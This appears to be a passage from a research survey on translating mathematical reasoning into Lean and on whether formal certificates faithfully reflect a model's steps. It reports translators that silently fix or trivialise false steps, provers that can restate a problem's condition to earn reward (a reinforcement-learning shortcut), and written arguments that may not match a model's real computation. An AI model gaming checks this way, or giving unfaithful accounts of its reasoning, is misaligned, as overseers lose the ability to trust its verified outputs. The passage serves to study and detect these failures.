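A translator can hide this kind of mistake by turning a false step into a true formal statement. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this *silent correction*. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to maths problems and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false. Eight translation systems then turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each result. Three language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, judged an average of 97.8% of the changes effective, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts on 95.9% of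 a sample of 219. When the prover proved the translation of a changed step, the translator had therefore almost certainly removed the error.

This happened in several ways:

- **Restoring the right value.** Given "2 × 54 = 118", StepFun's translator wrote a theorem with the correct product.
- **Discarding the content.** Given a false claim that a line segment was 12 units long, GPT-5.2 wrote the theorem 12 = 12.
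- **Changing the kind of number.** Given a false factorisation involving 1/(n² + 5n + 4), Qwen Plus made n a natural number. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so both sides became 0.
- **Making the premises impossible.** Given 3ˣ = 5 and the false conclusion 3ˣ⁺² = 51, Kimina's translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies the premise, so any conclusion follows from it.
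- **Assuming the conclusion.** Given a false formula for the change due to a customer, Claude Opus 4.7 added the formula as a premise.

The four translators trained for Lean all had high rates of silent correction. Of these, Goedel's was the best at translating correct steps and also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. The four general models silently corrected steps less often, but their prompt told them to keep mathematical errors and gave examples, which may explain part of the difference. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators to produce correct Lean encourages them to repair false steps, but they did not test the models before that training.

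On the harder sets, the share of false steps that Goedel's translator turned into provable statements was 9 to 11 percentage points higher when the errors came from simpler, rule-based changes, such as replacing a number. Cornish and colleagues think these errors were easier for the translator to detect and correct. Some of the simpler changes left the step true, but that would have raised the share for every translator, and Kimina's rose by only about 1 point.

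*LeanSide* (2026) reports a related problem in a system that helps students write proofs in English. Human experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 of these cases, the student had made a small mistake that left the dimensions mismatched, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix. The Lean statement wouldn't compile with the mistake in it, so the system fixed the mistake while responding to the compiler's errors. A checker's feedback can therefore lead a system to correct mistakes silently, even without further training.

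Silent correction also gives some evidence about where a certificate comes from. If the written result is 118 but the formal statement contains 108, the translator must have got 108 from something else. When developers use such a translator to check another model's reasoning, Lean may verify a step the other model never wrote.

The prover can't detect every inaccurate translation. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could write 0 = 0 for every true step and 0 = 1 for every false one. Such a translator would get a perfect score even though its translations kept none of the steps' content.

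### Checking each step locally

A prover can also miss an error by proving the right conclusion from the right premises in a different way. Suppose someone argues that n is a multiple of 4, so it is a multiple of 8, so it is even. A prover can easily show that multiples of 4 are even without using the middle claim, which is false for n = 4.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, address this by breaking an English proof into smaller steps and checking the suspicious ones separately. Before using a Lean result, they have a language model score how accurately the formal statement represents the step:

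score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. If the translation drops an assumption and scores 0.64 for its premises, 1 for its conclusion and 0.9 for its overall meaning, the total is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the total is below a set threshold, the system revises the statement. If that fails, it doesn't count the result as evidence.

The task was to find the first wrong step in each of 350 olympiad-style proofs, or to recognise that the proof was correct.

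| System, using GPT-5.4 | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judging the proof directly | 72.3% |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% |
| With a much looser accuracy check | 70.9% |
| Without the smaller steps | 60.9% |

With the looser check, the system did no better than GPT-5.4 judging alone, so valid Lean proofs were of little use here unless the translations were accurate. But the accuracy score comes from a language model, which may miss the same kinds of subtle change that the judge missed in the logic experiments.

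### Answers that restate the question

Some problems ask for an answer that the formal statement can't include, so developers can leave a slot for the prover to fill. If the problem is to find every real x with x² = 4, a useful answer is {−2, 2}. But the prover could also answer {x | x² = 4}, the set of all x with x² = 4. Lean accepts a proof that this is the solution set because it is the solution set by definition.

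Such an answer is correct and has a valid certificate, but the model hasn't solved the problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can learn this shortcut in reinforcement learning because it gets the same reward as a real solution. In their system, another model proposes several answers, and the prover selects one or more that it can prove. The prover may suggest its own answer only if all the proposed ones are whole numbers or finite decimals, and its answer must also be a number. These rules prevent the prover from copying the condition into the slot.

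The same setup can expose a bad translation. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts two, the formal statement must be wrong. One problem asks how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets 4. The translation left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6. Lin and colleagues gave the prover extra reward when a single proof worked for two or more answers, which helps find such cases. The method flagged at least 6.1% of statements from openly available translators and 1.8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rates are probably higher, because a wrong statement can still have only one provable answer.

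### From the written argument to the computation

Argument match connects a formal proof to a written argument, which may be unfaithful to the model's computation. Someone could turn Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 into a Lean proof that meets all five of Mao and colleagues' conditions. The proof would match the explanation but not the calculation shown in the attribution graph.

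The proofs from Pistis match Euclid's because Claude had his text to follow. They don't show how Claude would have proved the propositions without it, or how Euclid discovered his proofs.

When the formal proof and the written argument differ, the proof doesn't verify the argument. Suppose a model solving the problem about three consecutive numbers explains in English that it divided both sides by a + 1, but its Lean proof checks six cases. Lean has confirmed the result but not the division. The model may have found the answer by dividing and checked the cases only because Lean has a convenient tactic for them. It may also have checked the cases first, or recalled the answer and written both texts afterwards. We can't tell from the mismatch alone which text, if either, is faithful.

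A proof that matches the model's written reasoning is just as ambiguous, since the model may have reached the answer by a shortcut, then written a plausible argument for it and translated that argument into Lean.

Researchers could help test whether the Lean proof comes from the model's written argument by planting a false step in that argument before the model writes the proof. The model should get no compiler feedback, which might prompt a correction. If the false step appears in the Lean code, the model is probably translating its written argument. If the model writes the correct step without mentioning the error, it has another source for at least that part of the proof. Researchers would also need to have the model give its answer after the argument and check whether the planted error changes the answer.
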